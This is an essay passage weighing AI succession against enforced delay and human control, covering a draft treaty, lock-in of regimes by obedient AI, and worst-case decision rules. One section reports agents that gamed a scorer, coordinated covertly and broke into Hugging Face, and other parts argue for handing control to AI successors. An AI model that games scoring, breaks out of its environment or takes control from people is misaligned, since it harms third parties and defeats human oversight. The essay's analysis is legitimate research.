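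Christiano's main example is a strategy he calls implausible. People simulate the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Its members live in computers, so they might think much faster than humans, survive ecological disasters easily and have less trouble aligning their own AI systems. They would also be in much the same position as us, and Christiano finds the golden rule compelling here. If we were the simulated civilisation, we would want our simulators to trust us.

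Christiano would have the simulators trust a civilisation only after testing whether it is nice, meaning that it too would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. One reader objected that this test might be about as hard as aligning AI, because the simulators would have to predict what unfamiliar minds would do in circumstances that nobody could fully reproduce. Christiano answered that the simulators could run a great many experiments and even recruit some of the simulated people to explain how the others think. The simulators would then have far more evidence about those people than anyone has about AI systems today.

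Christiano therefore argues for selecting AI successors carefully. He called the question of which AIs would be good successors neglected and urgent, and his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy. In comments on the post, he also said that an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. He thinks that if its goals aren't good, valuable experiences are unlikely to arise on a large scale, since nobody will be trying to produce them. On this view, pointless aims are the most serious failure for anyone who hopes for a good AI-run future, and also the one people would find hardest to agree about.

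### The case for preserving humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that people should preserve humanity because humans, as sentient, conscious and rational beings, collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They also borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value of whatever it is part of. If there is no valuable life elsewhere, then life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe, and humans probably account for the largest share. Their extinction could therefore end most or all of what matters.

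This explains why the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that humans are irreplaceable. Kahane measures importance by contribution to a total, so Shiller could use the same argument if artificial creatures contributed more. Lavazza and Vilaça mention a similar irony from the philosopher Murphy, who observed that an obligation to give future people the benefits of life might end up justifying human extinction if humanity's descendants could benefit more by leaving human nature behind.

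Lavazza and Vilaça want people to build successors in response to a disaster, whereas Shiller recommends replacing humanity even when it faces no such threat. They imagine a slow disaster, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses, in which humans create humanoid robots to carry on what is valuable about humanity. These robots should be at least sentient or rational. A rational machine that feels nothing would therefore qualify, and Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even such a machine could pass on human knowledge to visitors from other planets. If value requires someone to experience it, such a machine would preserve very little of what is valuable about humanity.

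They are also fairly relaxed about a superintelligence that destroyed humanity before the robots were ready. They say nobody can know whether it would be the successor people wanted, but it would contain much of what humans have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and whose descendants included both good and bad people. A cautious person who shares their view of humanity's worth would probably ask for more assurance.

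### Guesses about the value of AI-run futures

In December 2023, Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much might be lost if AI successors took over. They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

| Who | Future | Value | Compared with |
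|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Aliens run the universe | 50–90% | Human control |
| Greenblatt | AIs that have taken over run the universe | 10–30% | Human control |
| Barnett | Unaligned AIs, built tomorrow | 15% | Aligned AIs, built tomorrow |
| Barnett | Unaligned AIs, built in 100 years | 25% | Aligned AIs, built tomorrow |

Greenblatt's low figure for AIs applies to those that seize power, which he thought had perhaps a 25% chance of happening. He argues that if AI systems have overthrown their makers, the makers probably failed to give them good values. He imagines a system that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text, after which its developers select it aggressively for results. Such selection could favour systems that trick their overseers and ruthlessly pursue reward, although he considered this example somewhat worse than what he expected. He doesn't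 object to successors merely because they aren't human. He would be pretty happy to leave the universe to dogs if somebody had carefully made them as intelligent as people, and he rates aliens fairly high because they would be in a position somewhat like ours. He also thinks that in an ideal future humans would use only a trivial share of all resources.

Barnett called the ranking of aliens above AIs "pretty bizarre", because AIs learn from human data and people will try hard to align them, whereas nothing pushes aliens towards human values. Evolution also favours deception, so he saw no reason to expect AIs to be especially dishonest. He suspected that people are biased in favour of beings that evolved. Barnett had seemed more optimistic than Greenblatt, but his figure for unaligned AIs built tomorrow is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. By the end, Greenblatt thought that they might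 disagree only slightly about the numbers.

The numbers are based on very little thought. Barnett said that he hadn't thought much about his exact figures. Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question, and guessed that everyone whose judgement he would rely on had together spent less than three years on it. Barnett later argued in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people place a low value on such futures partly because they picture a machine that only wants to make paperclips. A critic conceded in reply that none of the considerations they had listed made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

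Each figure may also cover very different possibilities. A value of 20% could mean that every AI-run future is mediocre, or that one in five is as good as human control and the rest have no value. Someone who cares about averages can treat these cases as the same, but a precautionary rule has to distinguish them because only the second involves a large chance of losing everything. The figures for AIs that seize power are also weak evidence about a handover to systems that people had chosen carefully.

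### Misbehaviour in present AI systems

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of how AI systems behave when nobody is watching closely. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in separate, supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and within four hours they had a general method for cheating. Some ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the automatic scorer worked. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face,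 most commonly to find out how to trick the scorer. They rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. One agent, quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, refused to take part because it judged another agent's uploads to be malicious.

The incident shows that present AI systems can pursue a score in ways their makers never intended, and can organise in large numbers to do it. This counts against Shiller's assumption that people will be able to choose the character of artificial minds, at least with current methods. The incident doesn't show what the agents would do with lasting power, or whether they want anything beyond success at their task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar incidents, and that METR wants independent researchers to study what "motives" lie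 behind such behaviour and how training produced them. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether a successor, trained by other methods for another purpose, would share those motives.

### Severity, plausibility and irreversibility

Whether succession is severe enough to trigger a precautionary rule depends on what comes with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish human extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable personal freedom. They count only the first three as existential risks. This seems right, because a kind and worthwhile successor might cause nothing worse than mere loss of control. Extinction at the hands of successors would clearly be severe enough. So would a future without experience or worthwhile aims, though how bad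 it was would depend on whether humans survived. If they lived comfortably beside their successors, the loss would mostly be of what the rest of the universe might have contained.

Harm to humans is the most plausible of these dangers, or at least the one with the best evidence. People can explain how it would come about, and present systems already break rules to reach their goals. The case that successors would have pointless aims is weaker, since it relies on analogies and on guesses such as Greenblatt's. Nobody can show whether successors would be conscious. Under a strong precautionary rule, this uncertainty may be enough to forbid a handover. A rule that required positive evidence might give no weight to the worry about consciousness until someone worked out how to test for it.

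Succession would also be very hard to reverse. Shiller's gradual replacement would let humans change course, but only while they still had the power to do so. Once successors decide the long-term future, humans can't correct a mistake unless the successors agree that it is one. Reflective successors might notice that they had treated people badly, and make amends. Successors with pointless aims would be less likely to object to them, and unconscious successors might never have any evidence that they lacked consciousness.

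## What could go catastrophically wrong if humans delay or keep control?

People could ruin the long-term future without handing it to AI successors. According to steps 3 and 4 of the paralysis argument, enforced delay and permanent human control of powerful AI each plausibly risk catastrophe. Both fears are largely about tyranny, but they need different evidence. An authority that stops people from building powerful AI might turn tyrannical because of the powers it needs for the job, while a government or company that commands powerful AI might do so because it no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

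### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty that shows what enforced delay might involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that developers are not on track to align superintelligence before they build it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last for decades.

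The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body to run inspections and propose rule changes. The main limits are on computing. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
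|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved techniques |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

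These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the prohibited amount of computation to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The limit on chips would make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitored level but two years to reach the prohibited one.

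Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Inspectors might live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use or fit chips with devices that let the council switch them off. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to turn it off. To train a medium-sized model, a company would have to show inspectors its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese officials on site.

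Better methods can also make AI more capable without extra computing, so the treaty would restrict research. Governments would ban or control work on more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials might interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which might be a manageable number to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

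The treaty also allows members to use force. If a state or group seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. They could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change, and the Executive Council would review what they had done. But the treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

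### How far enforcement might have to reach

A treaty that at first covered only large data centres might later have to cover much smaller computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to maintain the same limit on what people could build. A threshold of sixteen chips would fall to less than one chip after three years. Eventually people would be able to train dangerous models on ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so.

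The proposed research ban is meant to prevent this. Governments would watch several thousand specialists, and perhaps many more people in neighbouring fields, so that they would not later have to watch everyone with a computer. The ban on designing more efficient chips has a similar purpose, because such chips would make an illegal data centre smaller and easier to hide.

A research ban might only slow the problem down, however. One invention can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, and a comparable discovery could come with little warning. Another approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Under the draft, the technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, reducing the size of the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, or widening the definition of restricted research.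 Its director-general could make urgent changes immediately, but they would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

The powers a treaty needs also depend on when it starts. The draft mostly controls the training of new models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that people could make much progress towards superintelligence just by running existing ones. If a model can do AI research, inspectors also have to know what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty that began now would probably need wider powers than the draft provides.

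The treaty might also be hard to relax. The Executive Council can change the rules only by consensus, which protects other countries from either superpower acting alone but also lets one member block the other from loosening the limits. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for ending it, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the details open to debate. The people who judge whether the conditions have been met might be people whose jobs and influence depend on the treaty.

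### Surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what enforcement might look like if a dangerous technology became easy to make. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone had behaved well, a few people would probably have destroyed cities, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

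Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, global coordination problems cannot be reliably solved, and people have a wide range of motives, with some willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so his hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatened to end humanity.

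He thinks a general solution would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. As an example of what the policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings, and if something looks suspicious, an official can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, or less than 1% of the world's income.

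Bostrom doesn't recommend the Panopticon, and he says that he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, that might be "game over for political progress", because there would be no rival society to show people a better way. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and worries about relying too heavily on governance.

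In *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and stay in power. In an Econlib post (2008), he repeats his estimate of a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The chapter also gives conditional estimates of 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one.

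Caplan calls his estimates guesswork, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the next thousand years. Comparing the estimates is more useful than taking each one at face value. He thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times more likely under a single world government than in a world with as many countries as today. This is a good reason to worry about any plan that would merge the world's governments, even if it began with a sensible purpose.

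Scher and colleagues instead model their draft treaty on arms control, which has limited dangerous technologies without putting cameras around people's necks. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 surveillance cameras, and two government inspectors work at every American commercial nuclear power plant. AI chips may be easy to control in a similar way. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Very few private individuals own sixteen H100 chips. In Bostrom's terms, controlling materials can work when the ingredients are scarce, and those for frontier AI are still very scarce.

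This is a strong reply to the claim that enforcing a delay needs a police state from the first day. It is a weaker defence of a delay that lasts for decades, because it depends on powerful AI continuing to need rare and conspicuous equipment. Inspectors could keep working like nuclear inspectors if the research ban worked well. Otherwise, governments would have to choose between giving up the delay and watching many more people, and a government that believed human survival was at stake might choose to watch them.

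Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but say that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They think that without a halt, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They may well be right, and someone who compares risks should take the point seriously. But their argument doesn't help under a strong precautionary principle, which doesn't rank risks.

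The treaty would lead to permanent tyranny only if enforcement spread well beyond data centres, one group gained control of the enforcement powers, and no state remained strong enough to resist. The second step looks fairly unlikely, because the council would include two rival superpowers, each with a veto and its own intelligence services. But each step has a recognisable cause, so this is a more plausible route to catastrophe than Manson's route from emissions cuts to nuclear war. It would probably trigger a rule that requires only plausibility. A rule that requires good evidence might permit a narrow treaty and forbid the Panopticon.

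### What happens if enforcement fails

A treaty could also fail to stop superintelligence and leave worse people to build it. Bostrom notes that one developer's caution may do little good if many incautious ones rush in with the same technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

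Worldwide enforcement could fail to prevent this because inspectors cannot see everything. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. A secret project would also have fewer people looking for its mistakes, since its leaders could hardly ask outside researchers to test the system without risking exposure. Fear of discovery would give them a reason to hurry.

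The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the main treaty against their spread, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but they say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. They also admit that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon a treaty against superintelligence and build it themselves. After years of delay, both sides in the resulting race might have good reason to distrust each other.

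Preventing a breakout by force has its own dangers. Scher and colleagues mention the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be much riskier. Coalition members would promise not to treat a proper strike as an act of aggression, but a country outside the coalition would have made no such promise.

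A treaty's failure is no extra reason to fear delay if the same people would have built the same dangerous system without it. Delay makes things worse only if the secret developers are more reckless than those they replaced, or if enforcement starts a war that would not otherwise have happened. Both are possible, but a treaty that eventually failed might still have given alignment research more time, provided its restrictions had allowed enough of that research to continue.

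### How obedient AI could make a regime permanent

Tyrants have always needed soldiers to put down revolts, officials to run the country and workers to pay for it all. Any of these people may refuse, and even a ruler whom everyone obeys will die. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China began to change under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died, and Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky.

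In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself. AGI is AI that can do roughly any mental work that a person can. The goals could be good or bad, so a tyranny could last that long too.

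The regime begins by replacing the people it depends on. AI systems take over the work of officials, police and soldiers, with robots doing the physical work. If the systems are reliably obedient, they won't leak documents, refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. Once machines also do most productive work, the rulers no longer need a healthy and educated population to tax. Strikes and mass resignations, which have brought down governments before, become much less effective.

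Caplan worried about a cruder version of this. In a chapter excerpted on Econlib, he suggests that a totalitarian regime might use genetic tests to identify and exclude people with unwelcome political dispositions. That would take decades, and genes don't determine what anyone believes. Rulers with obedient AI could build loyal officials instead of screening people for loyalty.

Next the regime has to preserve its goals. In human institutions, goals change even when nobody wants them to, because each generation interprets the founders' instructions a little differently. Digital information can last much better, because the regime can keep many identical copies of its goals in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that have changed. A written constitution would still leave difficult cases to interpret, so the regime could also store an AI system that understood what the founders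 meant. When a new question arose, it could run a fresh copy of that system, ask for its judgement and shut it down before it could develop ideas of its own. Later AI systems would have to satisfy the original one before they received any power.

The rulers could then die without causing a succession crisis, because their machines would already have instructions to follow. If scientists learned how to stop ageing or copy human minds into computers, the rulers might not die at all.

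Finally, the regime must suppress its rivals. Inside its borders, AI systems could read every message and follow every suspected opponent. The East German secret police needed huge numbers of employees and informers for this work. Foreign rivals are harder to suppress, since a tyranny in one country can still lose a war or compare badly with its neighbours. To become permanent, the regime would need a decisive military lead or an agreement among the major powers to protect each other's rule. It could reduce the threat from earthquakes, pandemics and similar disasters by keeping spare copies of its systems far apart.

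Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that this would be possible, not that it is likely. Several states might keep one another in check. Developers might fail to make AI obedient enough, in which case the rulers could lose power to their own machines, which would be AI succession. A country could also design its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. This last safeguard is promising but awkward for anyone who wants permanent human control, because a machine that can refuse its commanders has some authority of its own. If humans can always override the refusal, the risk comes from whoever controls the override.

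The risk therefore grows as AI systems become more reliably obedient, which is one part of AI safety. Obedience makes a system safer for the people who give it orders, and for everyone else if those people are decent or accountable to voters, but much more dangerous for everyone else if they are neither. The risk is plausible and very severe, and it doesn't depend on any unsolved question about machine consciousness.

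The risk that AI could entrench a dictator mainly counts against building powerful AI and keeping it under human command. Without such AI, a tyrant would have no army of tireless soldiers and no machine to carry out his wishes for a million years after his death. He would still depend on mortal people who sometimes change sides. The risk is therefore a poor reason to oppose enforced delay, since delay keeps that AI from existing.

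The treaty would leave existing AI systems in use, and some can already help a government read its citizens' messages, though they can't replace its army. A larger problem is that the enforcers might exempt themselves. If the United States and China secretly kept developing powerful AI while stopping everyone else, they would have both the surveillance powers of the first danger and the obedient machines of the second. The draft forbids this and lets each country spy on the other to check, but that would offer little protection if the two governments cheated together.

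### Fixing today's moral errors in place

Decent people might also lock in something terrible. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) fears that AI systems might preserve the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans. The piece is a personal guest post, published in June 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world. Past societies accepted slavery, torture and wars of conquest, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no serious mistakes. If the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on all later generations, nobody would now be grateful to them.

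A catastrophe could happen if people built AI systems to follow current human values and then let them run the world. It could also happen more slowly if humans stayed in charge, took advice from AI and ignored whatever they didn't like. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore the advice that matters most. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and few people care much about the suffering of wild animals. If AI systems recommended a drastic change to protect beings that humans had overlooked, humans would probably refuse.

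Those beings might be digital minds, meaning conscious software. They could eventually vastly outnumber humans, so a mistake about how to treat them would affect far more individuals than any mistake about how to treat people. Bentham's Bulldog imagines galaxies full of conscious beings whose interests count for nothing. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans hand most important decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds for good reasons, but only after strong evidence that the systems are aligned, stable and good at philosophy.

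Bentham's Bulldog also expects a world with no particular moral direction if humans keep control, and guesses that it would have less than a tenth of the value of a world that followed a sensible compromise between moral theories. The compromise world would in turn have less than a tenth of the value of the best one. If so, human rule would lose over 99% of the future's possible value, even if everybody had a pleasant life. These guesses depend on contested views about whether it is good to create vast numbers of happy beings. Someone who cares mostly about how existing people fare would not consider this a catastrophe.

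The possibility of mass suffering is harder to dismiss. If humans created billions of conscious machines and mistreated them forever, that would be a catastrophe on almost any view. Humans would have to create such minds, fail to recognise their suffering or not care about it, and never correct the mistake. The last condition is the weakest part of the case against human rule, since people have sometimes corrected terrible mistakes, as when they abolished slavery. But abolition took centuries, and obedient AI could make it easier to suppress people who campaign for change.

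The proposed solution has a similar weakness. Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that handing over power is irreversible by saying that keeping it in human hands might be irreversible too. This is true if humans lock in their institutions or values. Otherwise, people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, while successors might not give it back. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this and suggests that an early handover should include a legal way for humans to regain control. Whether this difference justifies treating human control as a baseline is a separate question. The reflective AI that would correct our errors also doesn't exist yet.

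Mistreating digital minds across a galaxy would require advanced technology, as would a regime of obedient soldiers. If governments prevented people from building that technology, most of those minds would never exist. Enforced delay could still prolong existing wrongs, such as the treatment of farm animals, if better AI advice would have persuaded people to end them sooner.

### The cost of waiting

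Delay would also have victims even if everything went to plan. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. If superintelligence could cure these diseases, each year of unnecessary delay might lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. The treaty would reduce that number by allowing AI for medical research, but nobody knows how much narrower systems could achieve.

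Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about waiting, depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live. Since the future could last billions of years, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead asked what would be best for people already alive, and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

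In the simplest version of his calculation, people have an average of about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it succeeds and removes the effects of ageing. Their life expectancy would then be higher with superintelligence unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. Launching it at once may still not be best, because waiting can make success more likely. In many of his more detailed models, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A halt lasting several decades would have to be assessed separately.

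The 97% figure also leaves out everyone who would be born later. A person who cares about them, or who would rather have 40 safe years than gamble on 1,400, has good reason to accept only a much lower risk. Still, the calculation shows that waiting has a downside, and that an elderly person with no other hope of a cure might reasonably be more impatient than a young one.

Deaths from ageing are terrible, but they would not by themselves trigger a precautionary rule about catastrophe as this debate usually understands it, because humanity survives them and can later change course. A rule with a damage threshold low enough to count them would also cover many ordinary policies, as Sunstein's version did. Delay could meet the higher threshold if it left people unable to stop some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that AI would have prevented. A ban that nobody could ever lift might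 also meet it if most of what is worth achieving turned out to need the forbidden technology, since Bostrom counts permanently ruining humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

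## Do worst-case rules forbid every option or leave them tied?

Accepting AI successors, delaying them and keeping them under human command can all end in catastrophe, so critics of precaution often conclude that worst-case rules give no guidance. These rules can fail in different ways, though, and a fix for one failure may not fix the others.

A rule might forbid every option, as Sunstein thought the strong precautionary principle did, so that people do wrong whatever they choose. It might instead leave every option tied, so that all are permitted and people can choose by tossing a coin or on some other ground. Or it might leave the options incomparable, so that none is better than another but they aren't equally good either.

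A small bonus shows the difference between a tie and a failure to compare. If two job offers are exactly tied, an extra £100 makes one of them better. But if someone can't say whether a career in medicine would suit her better than one in music, an extra £100 on the doctor's salary is unlikely to settle it.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and represent how good the long-term future would be. The columns describe what AI successors would be like if they took over, and what humans would do with their power if they kept it.

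| Option | Good successors, accountable human power | Good successors, permanent human tyranny | Bad successors, accountable human power | Bad successors, permanent human tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept successors | 100 | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Enforced delay | 60 | −50 | 60 | −50 |
| Limited pause | 90 | 20 | 40 | −50 |

Accepting successors goes well whenever the successors are good, because humans no longer hold the power they might have abused. Enforced delay goes well whenever human power stays accountable. A limited pause gives up a little in the best case, and ends in catastrophe only if the successors and the humans both turn out badly. These outcomes for the pause depend on the generous assumption that people use the time to check the AI and that the authority behind the pause expires before it becomes entrenched. The table leaves out permanent human control, whose results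 would depend on the humans in charge, much as the results of delay do.

Five rules give these results:

| Rule | All three options | Without the pause | All three, with tyranny under delay at −49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject any option that could reach −50 | Rejects all | Rejects both | Permits only delay |
| Maximin | All tied | Both tied | Delay |
| Leximin | Pause | Accept | Delay |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Accept | Pause |
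| Dominance | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

The rule in the top row is the strong precautionary principle, with catastrophe set at −50. It rejects all three options because each has at least one −50 in its row. The pause has one and the others have two, but the number makes no difference under this rule.

Under maximin, the same three numbers produce a tie, because every option's worst outcome is −50. Someone who follows maximin can therefore choose the pause because it is popular or cheap, but the strong principle forbids that choice.

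One option dominates another only if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. No option here dominates any other. Adding a point to every score for delay would break a tie, but it would not make delay dominate any other option, so the options are incomparable rather than tied.

Leximin compares options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, but breaks ties by the second-worst outcome, then the third-worst, and so on. From worst to best, accepting successors scores −50, −50, 100 and 100, delay scores −50, −50, 60 and 60, and the pause scores −50, 20, 40 and 90. Leximin picks the pause because its second-worst outcome is 20, compared with −50 for the other two.

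Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. If the successors are bad and human power is accountable, accepting successors scores −50 and delay scores 60, a shortfall of 110. If the successors are good and the humans tyrannical, delay falls 150 short of acceptance and the pause falls 80 short. These are the largest shortfalls for each option, so the rule again selects the pause. Unlike maximin and leximin, minimax regret depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and nobody could defend such exact figures in a real dispute.

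Without the pause, leximin and minimax regret both favour accepting successors. Acceptance and delay are tied on their two worst outcomes, so leximin compares the next one, where acceptance scores 100 and delay scores 60. Minimax regret favours acceptance because its largest regret is 110, compared with 150 for delay. So a worst-case rule doesn't automatically support holding AI back. Whether it does depends on the scores and on whether anything like the pause is available.

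Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose a reckless scheme would score 200 if the successors were bad and human power were accountable, and −60 in every other case. The pause would then fall 160 short of the best option in the first case, and the scheme would fall 160 short in others. Delay's largest regret would still be 150, so the rule would select delay instead of the pause. Anyone who uses the rule to argue about AI therefore has to defend the whole list of options.

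### Why one point matters so much

Suppose tyranny under enforced delay scores −49 instead of the table's −50, perhaps because tyrants without advanced AI would find it harder to stay in power forever. Maximin and leximin now both pick delay alone. The strong principle also permits delay if its cut-off is exactly −50. Minimax regret still picks the pause, and delay's largest regret falls only from 150 to 149.

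The maximin tie therefore depended on scoring two very different disasters exactly alike, which nobody has a good reason to do. This makes the paralysis objection much weaker against maximin than against a rule that forbids options. Maximin will usually give an answer, but it can be a bad one. If accepting successors scored a million in both good cases, and delay scored −48 even when everything went to plan, maximin would still pick delay because its worst case is one point better.

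Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds a similar problem in a rule that first minimises the probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Such a rule needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. Its advisers agree that the number of patients needing intensive care might reach, at most, one fewer than would count as a catastrophe, and the government decides that the economy matters more. If the least reliable expert then suggests that there might be one more patient, the rule no longer lets any economic gain justify staying open.

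The government could make the line vague instead. But Stefánsson argues that the rule might then rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or else forbid every option, which brings back paralysis. He allows that the line may be sharp for human extinction, since nearly going extinct could be different in kind from going extinct. Tyranny, though, can be a little harsher or milder, or last a little longer, so a rule that treats it as a catastrophe has to specify where the catastrophe begins.

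Choosing between −50 and −49 may also be hard because nobody can say whether endless tyranny is worse than a galaxy of machines that feel nothing. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes how to model this with several defensible rankings instead of one. Suppose one ranking puts tyranny under delay at −49 and another puts it at −51. Maximin picks delay on the first ranking and rules it out on the second. If people may choose any option that comes top on at least one ranking, all three options remain open, but nobody has shown that they are equally good.

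Rough probabilities can help when exact ones aren't available. Stewart discusses a two-stage rule in which people first discard any option that isn't best on some acceptable estimate of the probabilities, then pick the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose people agree only that the chance of good successors is between 30% and 70%, that the chance of accountable human power is in the same range, and that the two are independent. On the original scores, delay is never best, so they discard it. The lowest expected value is −5 for accepting successors and −3.8 for the pause, so they pick the pause. If they raised the bottom of the range for good successors to 35%, they would pick acceptance instead. Such a small difference is arguably too little to rest a policy on, but evidence about the successors can now change the answer, which it can't do under plain maximin.

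### Peterson's theorem

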